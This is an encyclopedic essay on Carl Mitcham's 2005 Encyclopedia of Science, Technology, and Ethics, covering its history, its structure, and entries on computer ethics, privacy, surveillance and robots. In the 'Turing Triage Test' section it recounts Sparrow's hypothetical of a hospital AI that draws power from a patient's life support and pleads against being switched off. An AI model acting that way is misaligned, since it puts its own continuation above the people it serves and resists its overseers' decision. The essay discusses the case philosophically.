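# The Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Ethics (2005), edited by Carl Mitcham

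## How the encyclopedia came about and how it is arranged

The *Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Ethics* is a four-volume reference work on moral questions in scientific research, engineering and the use of technology. Macmillan Reference USA published it in 2005, with the American philosopher Carl Mitcham as editor-in-chief. The entries are in alphabetical order. Their subjects include whole fields of ethics, single inventions such as the airplane, government agencies, and thinkers from Plato to John Rawls. A second edition, under a new title, has a copyright date of 2014.

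Mitcham, born in 1941, is a philosopher of technology, who studies what technology is and how it affects human life. He helped found the Society for Philosophy and Technology in 1976 and later taught at the Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* uses his distinction between "humanities" philosophy of technology, which starts from what technology means for human life and culture, and "engineering" philosophy of technology, which starts from the work of engineers. His encyclopedia had to serve readers from both traditions.

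### The fields it draws on

Applied ethics deals with practical moral questions in particular fields, such as medicine, engineering or computing. The name became popular in the 1970s, according to *Applied Ethics*, an entry in a different reference work, and philosophers have never quite agreed on what it covers. On a narrow definition, applied ethics means using a general moral theory to solve a problem. For example, if a rule makes every act of a certain kind obligatory, and this act is of that kind, then this act is obligatory. A broader definition includes any use of philosophical methods to examine practical decisions and policies, even if it doesn't produce a solution. Mitcham's encyclopedia makes sense only on the broader definition. In his own entry, *Ethics: Overview* (2005), he calls the term "somewhat anomalous", since all traditional ethics applied to real life. The word "applied"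 distinguishes the field only from metaethics, the study of the structure of moral language, which philosophers developed in the first half of the twentieth century.

Two branches of applied ethics matter especially for this encyclopedia. Computer ethics is the study of ethical issues in developing and using computers. Information ethics is the study of ethical issues in creating, storing, sharing and using information, whether or not a computer is involved. A librarian who shows the police a card file of borrowers raises a problem in information ethics but not in computer ethics. A programming error that makes a hospital machine give the wrong dose is a problem in computer ethics, even if nobody's privacy is at stake. In practice the two fields overlap a good deal.

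The word "technoethics," meaning the ethics of technology in general, almost became the encyclopedia's title. *Technology and ethics* (Miller and Mitcham, 2021) lists among the field's questions the right ways to make things, the morality of producing and using technologies, and the place of technology in a meaningful life.

### From bioethics to the final title

The project grew out of bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. In his introduction to the *Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Ethics*, Mitcham traces the idea to an article on the philosophy of technology that he contributed to the first *Encyclopedia of Bioethics* in 1978. While writing it, he began to "dream of a more general encyclopedic introduction" to technology and ethics.

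He was well placed to have the idea, because a contributor to the *Encyclopedia of Bioethics* could see from the inside what an encyclopedia might do for a young field. On its page for the work, now called *Bioethics*, the publisher Gale describes the 1978 edition as the first reference work devoted to its field and says it helped define the discipline. Gale is promoting its own product, but a review of the *Encyclopedia of Bioethics (3rd edition)* (2005) gives the claim some support. It notes that bioethics was new and relatively undefined in 1978, and that the American Library Association gave the work its Dartmouth Medal for outstanding reference.

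Jacques Ellul and Hans Jonas persuaded Mitcham that bioethics was only part of what was needed. Ellul was a French critic of technology, often cited in debates about technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society steers technology. Jonas, a philosopher, held that modern technology reaches so much further in space and time than earlier human powers that inherited ethics is no longer adequate to guide its use. He proposed a new imperative, to act only in ways whose effects leave room for genuine human life to continue. If Jonas is right, a hospital ventilator and a nuclear power station raise the same underlying problem, and an encyclopedia limited to medicine would be too narrow.

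Mitcham pursued the thought in a survey chapter on the philosophy of technology for *A Guide to the Culture of Science, Technology, and Medicine* (1980), edited by Paul T. Durbin, one of his mentors. The encyclopedia came more than twenty years later, after Stephen G. Post suggested an "Encyclopedia of Technoethics" to Macmillan, with Mitcham as its possible editor. Post was editor of the third edition of the *Encyclopedia of Bioethics*, which Macmillan published in 2004. Mitcham was "primed to be enthusiastic", but argued that the work should cover ethics in relation to science as well as technology.

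This account is an editor's recollection, written when the work was finished. It is good evidence of what Mitcham wanted and who approached whom, but it does not cover what Macmillan hoped to gain. The opening of the introduction has also appeared on a blog. Readers can check it against the printed text through a library record for Mitcham's *Encyclopedia of science, technology, and ethics* (2005), which links to a full-text copy at the Internet Archive.

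Mitcham gives a second account of the title, with different reasons, in his encyclopedia entry *Technoethics* (2005). The Argentinian-Canadian philosopher Mario Bunge coined the word in 1974, three years after the chemical engineer and theologian Norman Faramelli had used "technethics" for a Christian ethics of technology. Bunge thought that engineers and managers had gained new responsibilities along with their new powers, and that existing moral theory was too underdeveloped to guide them. He wanted them to build a new theory themselves, out of science and technology, which was more radical than adding a branch to applied ethics. He argued that moral rules have the same structure as technological rules, some of which are grounded in science while others rest on nothing or on unsystematic experience, as the rules of the old crafts did. He thought a rational morality would consist of grounded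 rules.

Using Bunge's word, "technoethics", as the encyclopedia's title would have seemed to take his side, though Mitcham's stated objections are milder. Spanish and Italian writers had revived the term by the late 1990s as a parallel to "bioethics", but Mitcham thought the prefix sounded wrong, because "bio" suggests life while "techno" suggests something hard-edged and loud, as in techno music. He also reports that the title would have been inadequate for connecting fields as far apart as computer ethics and environmental ethics, along with history, literature and philosophy. He calls the final title "expansive if less catchy".

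### What joining the two halves meant

According to its library summary, the *Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Ethics* (2005) deals with professional ethics in scientific and technical work, and also with the broader moral, social and political issues that such work raises. Professional ethics concerns conduct within the work, such as how a researcher treats data or what an engineer owes to the people who will cross a bridge. The broader issues concern effects on people outside these professions.

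An editor does not have to cover professional ethics and applied ethics together. *Applied Ethics* warns against treating professional ethics as a part of applied ethics, because professional ethics extends beyond philosophy into the professions themselves, while problems such as abortion or just war extend beyond professional conduct. An encyclopedia of research and engineering ethics alone would have been shorter and still respectable. Chadwick's *Encyclopedia of applied ethics* had already divided the subject another way, organising 281 long articles under twelve categories, including biomedical ethics and environmental ethics, so that each topic belonged to a recognised field.

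The best argument for Mitcham's choice comes from an entry he wrote with two colleagues. In *Technology: Overview*, Briggle, Mitcham and Ryder (2005) point out that technical knowledge is hard to separate from its applications, so it may not be feasible to leave the ethics until after the knowledge exists. Governments and publics also shape what engineers design, through technical standards, regulation and policy. An engineer deciding how much testing is enough therefore faces a political question about acceptable risk, which a reader who looks up only the code of conduct will miss. Mitcham kept to this plan in a later textbook, *Ethics and Science* (Briggle and Mitcham, 2012), which covers both the research process and the society around it.

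Mitcham's *Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Ethics* (2005) covers a deliberately wide range of subjects. The publisher's description promises entries on "specific religions, linguistic and cultural perspectives, and philosophical positions", and *Ethics: Overview* suggests a reason for including them. Mitcham divides modern ethics broadly into consequentialism, which judges acts by their effects, and deontology, which judges them by duties and intentions. He sees both as attempts to cope with the loss of an older idea, that nature itself shows what is good. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas still held that idea, and Mitcham finds affinities to it in Hinduism and Buddhism. Because such traditions do not share the assumptions behind modern science and technology, they give readers a basis for questioning them. Mitcham suggests that the disagreements among these traditions may be one of their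 chief benefits.

He also warns, unusually for an encyclopedia of ethics, that ethics has dangers of its own. It can slow economic development, turn a technical dispute into a righteous one in which nobody will compromise, and disguise self-interest. Calling a problem "ethical" may also hide its aesthetic, metaphysical or theological aspects. If so, an encyclopedia containing only ethical theory would mislead its readers, and the entries on religions and cultures help prevent this. One would have to read those entries to judge how well they do so.

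The publisher also calls the set "the first authoritative and comprehensive reference" on its subject. The claim to be first depends on the words "authoritative" and "comprehensive," because there were earlier encyclopedias. Chadwick's had been out for several years, and Mitcham lists a shorter selection from it among his recommended reading. Facts on File had published its *Encyclopedia of ethics in science and technology* in 2002. The description is more useful as a record of the market Macmillan had in mind, which was the many courses in applied and professional ethics, working professionals, and general readers. Because it was written to sell the set, it can't show whether those people used it.

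### Finding an entry

Mitcham's encyclopedia has four alphabetical volumes, covering A–C, D–K, L–R and S–Z. The last volume also contains the appendices and the index. The set has 2,378 numbered pages, plus front matter that runs to page cxiv (114).

Witte and Cargill, in *Selected Reference Works, 2005-2006*, a survey by reference librarians at Columbia University, offer an independent description of the rest. Eight introductory essays look at the relations among science, technology and ethics from different angles, and the editors recommend them to readers who want a synthesis. The front matter has a List of Articles, followed by a List of Contributors, and a Topical Outline, which regroups the alphabetical entries by type. Overviews have a heading of their own there, and so do case studies, concepts, issues, individual people, and the perspectives of religions and schools of philosophy.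 Each entry carries its contributor's name, cross-references and a bibliography. Five appendices close the set:

- an annotated bibliography
- a list of internet resources
- a glossary
- a chronology, which stops at 2004
- a collection of ethics codes

The outline matters more here than it would in a dictionary of chemistry, because readers with a moral worry often don't yet have a word to look up. The publisher's description, for example, opens by asking whether governments and corporations should face limits on monitoring personal e-mails. A reader with that question could try the index first or scan the outline under issues. If neither works, the overview entries are meant to help readers find a heading that fits a vague question.

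*Technology: Overview* shows how this works. Briggle, Mitcham and Ryder sort technology into objects, knowledge, activities and intentions, and end most parts of the discussion with directions to other entries. A reader who thinks of the monitoring as equipment finds a pointer to "Computer Ethics". One who thinks of it as a question of who may hold and exchange knowledge finds "Intellectual Property" and "Expertise", then the more general "Computer Ethics" and "Information Ethics". One who thinks of it as an activity that people do at work under rules can go to "Professions and Professionalism" or to an entry on an engineering society. The three admit that their categories are provisional, and the same e-mail can fall under all of these, but they are useful because each one directs readers to other entries.

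A reader of the print edition needs three volumes to follow these references. The overview is in the fourth volume, "Computer Ethics" in the first and "Information Ethics" in the second. The list of related entries at the end of the overview includes "Computer Ethics" but not "Information Ethics", which appears only in the running text, so anyone who skips to the list will miss it. The bibliography lists sources outside the encyclopedia, including textbooks such as Herman Tavani's *Ethics and Technology* (2003) and the Online Ethics Center, a website for engineers and scientists.

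The number of entries in the 2005 edition is harder to determine than the number of pages. On its page for the second edition, *Ethics, Science, Technology, and Engineering*, Gale advertises more than 800 entries, over 150 of them new. Subtracting the new entries does not give the 2005 count, because Holbrook and Mitcham combined some of the old topics into composite entries for the second edition.

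Witte and Cargill describe the contributors as an international group of academics and experts but do not say how many there were. University publication lists show some of the range. *Darwin, Charles* (2005) is by an academic who works in English language and literature at an American university. *Sociological ethics* (Stoerger, 2005) appears on the list of a school of communication and information. Weijer, another contributor, later held a post at the University of Western Ontario in Canada. These few cases show that Mitcham recruited outside philosophy departments and outside the United States, but not in what proportion.

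The entries were commissioned. In a note titled *Encyclopedia of Science, Technology and Ethics*, Miah (2006) mentions being invited to write on sport technology. The set had come out in late 2005, and in April 2006 Miah was still waiting for the library's copy and asking whether anyone knew the page numbers.

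## The entries on computers and information

*Technology: Overview* refers readers worried about monitored e-mail to "Computer Ethics", an entry by Deborah G. Johnson. Her 1985 textbook, *Computer Ethics*, was the first in the field and the leading one for more than a decade, according to Terrell Ward Bynum's survey *Computer Ethics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The website Encyclopedia.com reprints Johnson's *Computer Ethics* (2005) with articles of the same title from other reference works, but doesn't name the book it came from. The evidence that it belongs to Mitcham's set is the list of cross-references at the end, which runs from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Video Games".

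### Johnson's account of the field

Johnson starts from the usual definition of computer ethics and adds that the field also examines the issues distinctive to an "information society", one in which computing has significantly changed what people do and how institutions work. This second definition is looser, since almost any moral problem in such a society will involve a computer somewhere. She accepts that the field overlaps with information ethics, media ethics, medical ethics and several others.

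Her history's main thesis is that ethical issues have appeared in roughly the order in which the technology developed. Early computers were mainframes, huge and expensive machines that only large organisations could run. Governments used them for calculations and for databases of personal records. The first worry, apart from how thinking machines would affect human self-understanding, was therefore the power of central government, or "Big Brother". Major American reports on records and privacy came out in 1972, 1973 and 1977.

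Microcomputers then brought computing to small businesses and homes. The fear of Big Brother eased somewhat, and attention moved to software, which had suddenly become valuable. People asked whether anyone could own a program, whether copyright, patents or trade secrecy would protect it, and who was to blame when it failed. In the 1980s hackers broke into systems and rejected the idea of property in software. The Internet reopened most of these questions in the 1990s, because copying took almost no effort, users could hide their names, and nobody was sure which country's laws applied.

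The thesis explains well why privacy began as a complaint about governments, since few others could afford computers. Other cases don't fit it as closely. Bynum reports that Donn Parker, at the research institute SRI International, was already collecting examples of computer crime in the mid-1960s, long before the hackers of Johnson's third stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was writing about the social effects of automatic machinery in 1948, when digital computers were still new. Johnson herself gives the Big Brother fear a second cause, the recent fight against totalitarianism, so politics also affects which uses of technology people fear. Her claim is still reasonable, because she writes only that the issues "seem to follow" the sequence.

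Johnson's entry has a few slips. She says there were no laws against breaking into computers or duplicating software when hackers first drew attention in the 1980s, but she has just described court cases over the ownership of video games, and Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. She also gets the names of the Association for Computing Machinery and the Free Software Foundation slightly wrong, which matters in a reference work because readers will look them up.

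### Professions, hackers and the Internet

Johnson then turns from the history to four persistent issues: professional ethics, privacy, hackers and crackers, and the Internet. She bases professional ethics on an information society's dependence on people whose expertise others can't check. Organising these people into professions, she argues, is one way to make sure they use it well. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer professionals, has a code of ethics, and it wrote another for software engineers jointly with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Both codes include duties to avoid harm, to be honest, and to serve the interests of clients, employers and the public.

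Johnson concedes that such codes may not regulate behaviour well, but she values them because they tell the public what to expect and give an employee something to point to when an employer orders bad work. This defence is modest but practical. It is weaker for computing than for medicine because, as she notes, academic computer scientists, programmers and software marketers have very different jobs and may have little in common to write a code about.

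Johnson distinguishes hackers from crackers, as people originally did. A "hacker" was someone who loved working out what computers could do, while a "cracker" broke the law. Many hackers support open source software, which anyone may use and modify, and the Linux operating system came out of that movement. Johnson treats hackers as a counterculture that makes an argument about property. She finds the ethics of cracking "not particularly deep", since crackers simply interfere with people doing what they have every right to do. Political activism online, or "hacktivism", doesn't fit neatly into either category, and she doesn't settle whether it is legal.

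In her view, three features make the Internet unique. It allows many people to communicate with many others across the world, cheaply and in real time. It gives them a certain kind of anonymity. And it makes everything reproducible, so users can copy or alter text, music and programs without limit. Each feature has a good and a bad side. Anonymity can protect a student from prejudice about race or sex, and may help victims of rape or domestic violence talk to one another. It also lets an employee pose as a customer and praise the company's product in a chat room.

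Johnson attributes only "a certain kind" of anonymity to the Internet. Users are often anonymous to each other, but much less so to whoever holds the records, since she also says that reproducibility means all activity on the Internet leaves a record that someone can trace. Her discussion of privacy is about those record-holders.

### The panopticon argument

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the panopticon. Its cells, each with a glass inner wall, form a ring around a tower from which one guard can see into all of them. The prisoners can't see the guard, so they behave as if someone is watching even when the tower is empty. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later used the design to describe how power works in modern societies. Johnson draws on Bentham, Foucault and a 1995 article by Jeffrey Reiman to explain what is wrong with collecting so much personal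 data.

She argues that computers make much of what individuals do open to observation, and that people who know this adjust their behaviour to suit whoever may be watching. If this happens to a significant extent, they may conform for fear of the consequences and lose some of their ability to act freely and think critically. Democracy needs citizens with those abilities, so she concludes that a loss of privacy can damage a whole society.

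Her example is the web cookie, a file that a website places on a visitor's computer so that it can recognise the visitor next time. The site may use this record to give better service, but someone can also combine it with data from other sites to build a fuller picture of the visitor than any single site would have.

Johnson raises the objection that most people never notice the collection of their data, so it should have no panoptic effect. A prisoner who has never heard of the tower has no reason to behave differently because of it. She grants that the objection may be right, but replies that people may not stay unaware. As they get used to living in an information society, they may see how organisations combine data from various places and use it in decisions about credit, insurance, education and jobs.

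As a forecast, this has held up well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* cites the revelations of Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, as evidence that government agencies routinely collect and search data on telephone conversations, internet searches and electronic payments. After Snowden released the documents in 2013, it was hard to claim that nobody knew about such collection.

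But the argument holds only if awareness also changes people's behaviour, and McQuade and Danielson's *Monitoring and Surveillance* (2005), another entry in this group, gives reasons to doubt that it will. They think Foucault's picture is exaggerated, because people under observation have strategies of their own. The simplest is not to act as if someone is always watching. For example, drivers know that the police patrol only some of the roads with radar warning signs, so they don't always slow down, and some buy radar detectors. McQuade and Danielson also point out that most populations are less confined than prisoners. A web user who learns about cookies can delete them or stop caring about them.

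It is also odd to rest the case for privacy on awareness. If the harm comes from knowing about the observation, then perfectly secret collection does no harm, and a company could solve the problem by hiding its cookies better. Johnson can't want that conclusion, because the credit and insurance decisions in her own reply hurt people who never suspected anything.

Van den Hoven's *Privacy* (2005) gives four moral grounds for protecting personal data. First, others can use the data to harm someone, as a thief does with a password. Second, individuals are in a poor position to bargain over their data or to check that a company keeps its promises. Third, information that is harmless in one setting, such as a hospital, can lead to discrimination in another, such as an insurance office. The fourth is moral autonomy, a person's freedom to experiment, make mistakes and criticise themselves without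 an audience. Only the fourth resembles the concern about the panopticon, since the other three apply even if the person never finds out about being watched.

Johnson therefore answers the objection as stated, since invisible collection can become visible, but she says only that the panoptic effect may follow and doesn't show that it will. Workplace e-mail would have been a stronger example than the cookie. McQuade and Danielson cite a 2003 American Management Association survey in which more than half of US companies monitored employees' e-mail in some form and 22 percent had dismissed someone for breaking e-mail rules. An employee at such a company has a good idea of who is watching and can be fired for what the employer finds.

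Johnson asks whether employers should monitor employees with software, but doesn't answer the question. She offers it as an example of a "policy vacuum", the philosopher James Moor's term for a situation in which computers let people do something new that no rules yet cover. McQuade and Danielson recommend seeking consent, educating people about the technology, reserving surveillance for more serious cases, and perhaps strengthening norms against surveillance in private spaces. Unfortunately, Johnson's cross-references include "Special Effects" and "Gates, Bill" but omit "Monitoring and Surveillance", "Privacy" and "Information Ethics".

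The two entries also use the word "surveillance" differently. McQuade and Danielson use it only for the targeted observation of people suspected of wrongdoing, and call routine recording "monitoring". On their definition, a shop system that records buying habits isn't surveillance, and a cookie probably isn't either. Johnson uses the word more broadly, fearing a "surveillance society" made of such records.

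### Information ethics and its neighbours

Not all questions in information ethics involve computers. Elrod and Smith's *Information Ethics* (2005) opens with questions about whether librarians should ever remove controversial books from the shelves and whether a scientist should post the genome of the Ebola virus on the Internet.

The two fields also have different origins. Elrod and Smith trace information ethics to the professional codes of librarians, who had long defended the right to read and the confidentiality of borrowers' records. They compare this with bioethics, which grew out of medical ethics when the questions became too large for doctors alone. The term "information ethics" appeared in library literature in the late 1980s, but Capurro (2013), in *Information Ethics*, traces the field back to arguments about free speech in the Greek city-state. The choice of origin affects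 the field's purpose, since a librarian's code is mostly about serving users, while the Greek debate was about what a citizen may say.

Elrod and Smith organise the subject under five themes: community, ownership, access, privacy and security. Some of their best examples concern ownership. A library keeps the paper journals it buys but may lose all access to an electronic journal when the licence expires. American copyright once lasted fourteen years after publication and now runs for seventy years after the author's death. Under access, they report more than 6,000 attempts to remove or restrict books in the United States between 1990 and 2000.

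The themes are most useful when several apply at once, as in Iceland, where a private company, with parliament's approval, had begun to combine the population's genealogical, medical and genetic data to find new drugs. Elrod and Smith ask who should own the data, who should have access to it, and whether coding the names protects anyone if the rest of the record could identify them. Like Johnson on policy vacuums, they mostly raise good questions rather than answer them. They also apply Moor's idea of policy vacuums to data mining after terrorist attacks, so the two fields share a method as well as many topics.

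Van den Hoven's narrower entry gives four grounds for data protection and sets out rival theories of privacy. One holds that privacy is valuable because it makes personal information scarce, so people can show how close they are to someone by what they share. Another reduces privacy to a property right. Van den Hoven doubts that regulators can inspect every use of data, and wants engineers to build privacy into software from the start.

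In the entry on cyberspace, Araya leaves most of the ethics to "Internet", "Cyberculture" and "Computer Ethics", explaining that people increasingly use "Internet" to mean cyberspace as well. The digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to computing, has its own heading, which Elrod and Smith refer to. According to *Ethical reflections on the digital divide*, many writers simply assumed that the gap was a moral issue and that it belonged to computer ethics. A separate heading let the editors include the topic without deciding whether either assumption was right.

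Kline's *Wiener, Norbert* (2005) is a short biography of the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener stopped doing military work after the atomic bombings of Japan. In 1947 the press reported that he had refused to share his wartime research with a company developing guided missiles. He argued that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought automated factories could end inhuman forms of labour, but expected ruin if their owners used them only to exploit people. Kline presents him as a scientist with a conscience and doesn't connect him with computer ethics.

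### Beside the Stanford survey

Bynum begins with that connection. In his survey, which was online by the spring of 2002, he traces computer ethics to Wiener's wartime work and regards Wiener's 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its foundation, though others ignored it for decades. Johnson never mentions Wiener. Bynum's own account makes her omission easier to defend, because a book that nobody in the field was using can hardly have shaped it. Still, a reader of Mitcham's encyclopedia could read both "Computer Ethics" and "Wiener, Norbert" without learning that anyone had linked Wiener to the field.

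Much of the rest was standard. Bynum and Johnson both cover privacy, software ownership, computer crime and professional codes, and both treat Moor's idea of policy vacuums as central. Both also suggest that computer ethics may merge into ethics in general once computers are an ordinary part of life, a prediction Johnson made first.

Bynum and Johnson differ most in their coverage of work. Bynum starts his list of topics with computers in the workplace and discusses lost jobs, injuries from repetitive movement, and "de-skilling", in which a pilot or factory worker ends up watching a machine do the skilled part. Johnson has no section on these topics. Bynum also gives more space to global questions, such as whether the Internet will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Johnson is better on hackers. Bynum treats them as a security problem and repeats the argument that every break-in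 does harm because the owner must check the whole system for damage.

Bynum's survey leaves out the panopticon, but Johnson isn't the only one to discuss it. Moor's *Computer Ethics* (1996, 2005), written for a different encyclopedia, mentions the fear of a "panopticon society" in one sentence. Johnson adds the full argument, with an objection and a reply that readers can test.

More recent surveys have new material on who conducts surveillance. The current version of *Privacy and Information Technology* uses Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" to discuss companies such as Google and Facebook, whose business depends on personal data. It also adds large-scale digital surveillance in China. The reference publisher EBSCO now counts the use of artificial intelligence among the main topics of information ethics. Stanford has renamed its survey *Computer and Information Ethics*, joining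 two fields that Mitcham's encyclopedia kept under separate headings.

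## The entries on robots and artificial intelligence

The first cross-reference in Johnson's *Computer Ethics* is to "Artificial Intelligence", one of a small group of entries on machines that move, play, talk or reason. The main entry is *Robots and Robotics* (volume 3, pages 1654–1656). The copy on Encyclopedia.com is unsigned, but the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow almost certainly wrote it. He signed the related entry *Androids* (2005), and both bibliographies list two of the same books with almost identical notes. Monash University, where Sparrow worked, lists *Robots and robotics* (2005) and *Androids* (2005) among its research publications. The best evidence is that the central idea of *Robots and Robotics*, the "Turing Triage Test", comes from Sparrow's paper *The Turing Triage Test* (2004).

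In *Robots and Robotics*, Sparrow defines robots as programmable machines that can move in their physical environment and interact with it. Karel Čapek popularized the word in his play *R.U.R.*, where it meant a race of manufactured humanoid slaves. Sparrow's definition excludes web "bots" and other programs because they can't manipulate the physical world, and he considers it debatable whether remote-controlled devices count. Read strictly, the definition would also exclude a welding arm bolted to a factory floor, though he says that the vast majority of existing robots are industrial. He then separates the issues that existing machines raise from the more speculative ones that would arise if robots became conscious or genuinely intelligent.

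### Work and war

Sparrow begins with work, which Johnson mostly left out. Robots had so far mainly displaced people from manufacturing jobs, many of them skilled and well paid, and so may have made people less happy. But they had also spared people repetitive and sometimes dangerous work, and made production more efficient. Sparrow weighs these effects on human happiness but doesn't reach a total. Adding up happiness this way can obscure who gains and who loses, since slightly cheaper cars for millions of buyers might outweigh the ruin of one factory town. He mentions distribution only when he suggests that access to robots could become a source of inequality.

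His arguments about war are more specific, and most have two sides. Robots can keep an army's own soldiers out of danger, but a government that expects few casualties may go to war more readily. Precise weapons can spare civilians, but if only one side has them, Sparrow expects more asymmetrical warfare, in which one side is much stronger than the other, and therefore more civilian deaths. He doesn't explain why asymmetrical warfare would kill more civilians. Presumably a weaker side that can't face such weapons in the open will hide among civilians or attack easier targets.

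Sparrow also asks who is responsible when a weapon goes astray and kills people whom the rules of war protect. The candidates would include the commander, the operator, the manufacturer and the programmer, but he does not answer the question. It is harder to answer for the fully autonomous robots he expected industrialised countries to use than for remote-controlled devices, whose targets a person chooses.

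### Robot pets and substitute people

In discussing robot pets, Sparrow asks whether robots are appropriate objects of emotional attitudes. If they aren't, it may be wrong to design a toy to win a child's affection. Danielson's entry *Robot Toys* (2005) provides evidence on this by comparing Lego MindStorms, a kit for building programmable robots, with Furby, a plush electronic pet. Both came out in 1998. Furby had sensors for light, touch, sound and infrared, but a single motor moved its ears, eyes, mouth and body. More than 12 million Furbies sold in one year. A blob of epoxy hid the electronics, and the manufacturer didn't document what the toy could do, so buyers had trouble finding out whether it really learned.

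Danielson reports that Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers, found children describing their Furbies as "sort of alive", partly because they were attached to the toys and partly because they imagined the toys might be attached to them. Another study found that owners of Aibo, Sony's much more capable robot dog, were more cautious and "rarely attributed moral standing" to it. So people can be fond of a machine without thinking it has moral claims on them.

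Danielson also expects technology and attitudes to change rapidly, which worries him because it leaves little time for ethical reflection. Furby reached the shops in less than a year, at less than half the expected price. The industry could then produce the next version quickly, for children who were already used to the idea.

In *Androids*, Sparrow divides machines in human shape into clever imitations of people, artificial persons, and intelligent artefacts in between, whose capacities fall short of a person's. Only the imitations existed in 2005. He thinks using them as substitute friends, caregivers or lovers is probably unethical, because it replaces genuine ethical relationships with false ones. This argument works best where a genuine relationship was available, for example if relatives buy a machine so that they can stop visiting a grandparent. It is weaker for someone who has no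 visitors, and Danielson mentions that robotic pets had proved useful in rehabilitation in Japan.

### The argument that a robot could be a person

In the speculative half of *Robots and Robotics*, Sparrow sets out what much contemporary moral theory implies about robots:

1. A being's moral status, its standing as something whose interests count in their own right, depends on its capacities.
2. If a being can feel pain, people have an obligation to avoid causing it pain.
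3. If a being is self-conscious, can reason and has desires about its future, people owe it the same regard and respect as a human person.

People would therefore have to avoid hurting a robot that could feel pain, and would have to treat a robot that could reason about its future as a person. Sparrow adds that it would be appropriate to grieve for such a robot, to feel remorse for killing it, and sometimes even to save it instead of a human.

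The conclusion is conditional, so someone could accept it and still deny that any robot will ever feel pain. They might argue that only living creatures with nervous systems like ours can suffer. In *The Turing Triage Test*, Sparrow gives the usual reply, functionalism. It holds that pain is any state that plays the same role as pain in us, such as making us pull back from a flame, regardless of what the body is made of. He thinks that anyone who accepts that a machine could be intelligent needs a further reason to deny that it could suffer.

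Sparrow's encyclopedia entry presents the mainstream theory fairly but leaves out his main objection to it, so a reader could easily suppose that he accepts the argument from capacities. In the 2004 paper he treats it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that discredits its premises by drawing an absurd conclusion from them. Engineers could keep expanding a machine's memory, rationality and even its sensitivity to pain until it surpassed every human being. If capacities are what count, then after a brief period of equality people would always have to save the machine and let the patient die. Sparrow finds this unacceptable and concludes that being a person can't be just a matter of having certain capacities.

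### The Turing Triage Test

Sparrow named his test after the mathematician Alan Turing and after triage. Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine can think if people can't tell it from a human being in a typed conversation. Triage means deciding which patients to treat when there aren't enough resources for all of them. According to *Robots and Robotics*, humans will know that robots are moral persons when choosing between the survival of a robot and that of a human feels to them like "a genuine moral dilemma".

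In the 2004 paper, Sparrow sets the test in a hospital where a fire has cut off most of the power. The senior medical officer has two patients on life support and will soon have enough electricity for only one. A diagnostic AI, running on its own battery, advises on which patient has the better chance, and the officer chooses. Then the battery fails, and the AI begins to draw the power that is keeping the remaining patient alive. Switching it off will fuse its circuits permanently, and it pleads for its existence. Sparrow stipulates that no other lives depend on the decision, so only the moral status of the patient and the machine matters. The AI is a person if this second choice is a dilemma roughly as difficult as the first.

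One objection is that the officer's feelings may be wrong. They may be too generous, as children's feelings about Furbies probably are. In *Turing Tests* (2005), Danielson points out that people tend to overestimate what computer programs can do. The officer's feelings may also be too harsh. Danielson reads Turing's original game as a precaution against prejudice, since the interrogator can't see which player is the machine, but Sparrow's medical officer can. People have often felt no remorse for terrible wrongs to other human beings, and their lack of remorse wasn't evidence that the victims didn't matter.

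Sparrow anticipates the first half of the objection. He knows that people call their laptops "temperamental", and that a few say they grieve when a machine "dies". He doubts that they mean it, because anyone who believed that a machine had feelings would have to think other people callous for ignoring its feelings, and typically nobody thinks this. His test is therefore about which responses make sense, and a survey of what people feel wouldn't settle that.

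Sparrow explains why grief for a machine doesn't make sense by drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who in turn relies on Peter Winch and Ludwig Wittgenstein. In their view, a person is a being to whom remorse, grief and sympathy are fitting responses. When someone burns a hand, we see the pain in their face and body rather than infer it, and anyone who seriously doubted it would be confused.

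Sparrow argues that machines are different, and he asks readers to imagine one that looks like a filing cabinet covered in flashing lights. An engineer explains which patterns mean pain and which mean happiness, and people start to treat the machine accordingly. Then she comes back and says that she was reading the wrong manual. Sparrow thinks that no analysis of the machine's behaviour or structure could then remove the doubt about whether she is right this time or whether the machine is faking, and that this doubt destroys any sympathy people had. People would have the same doubt about an android with a perfect human face as soon as they learned that it was an artefact. He leaves open only the case of machines with organic bodies.

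This is a reasonable answer to the worry about Furbies, because a child's attachment may not survive learning how the toy works, but it is a poor answer to the worry about prejudice. A machine that did suffer would still fail the test, because people couldn't rule out that it was faking. And if knowing that a factory made the android is enough to disqualify it, the test is then measuring its origin rather than its expressiveness. The encyclopedia entry avoids this difficulty by suggesting only that robots may need to express subtle emotions through their bodies to become persons, which makes personhood sound like an engineering problem.

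A narrower limitation is that the test detects only the full standing of a human person, although Sparrow accepts that machines might have a standing more like a dog's. The test therefore can't be used to assess the middle category of androids in his own entry.

In *Turing Tests*, Danielson describes an alternative that directly extends Turing's game. A program that could discuss complex ethical issues so well that people couldn't tell it from a person would arguably deserve moral standing. He objects that ethics requires the ability to act as well as to talk, and that the game rewards deception, so a programmed con artist might pass it while an honest but naive being failed. Sparrow's test has the advantage that the machine doesn't have to imitate anyone.

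Sparrow returned to the test in a later paper, arguing that without a way to tell when machines have moral standing, researchers may inadvertently kill the first intelligent beings they create. That is a good reason to want a test, but a test that every electronic machine must fail could not prevent such killings.

### Machines more intelligent than humans

At the end of *Robots and Robotics*, Sparrow asks how robots should treat people. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who coined the word "robotics", gave his robots three laws, in order of priority: not to harm humans, to obey them, and to protect themselves. Sparrow calls the laws a famous attempt at an answer and notes that Asimov's own stories show how much more is necessary. The entry refers readers to "Asimov, Isaac" and to "Artificial Morality", the name for attempts to build or model machines that act on moral rules.

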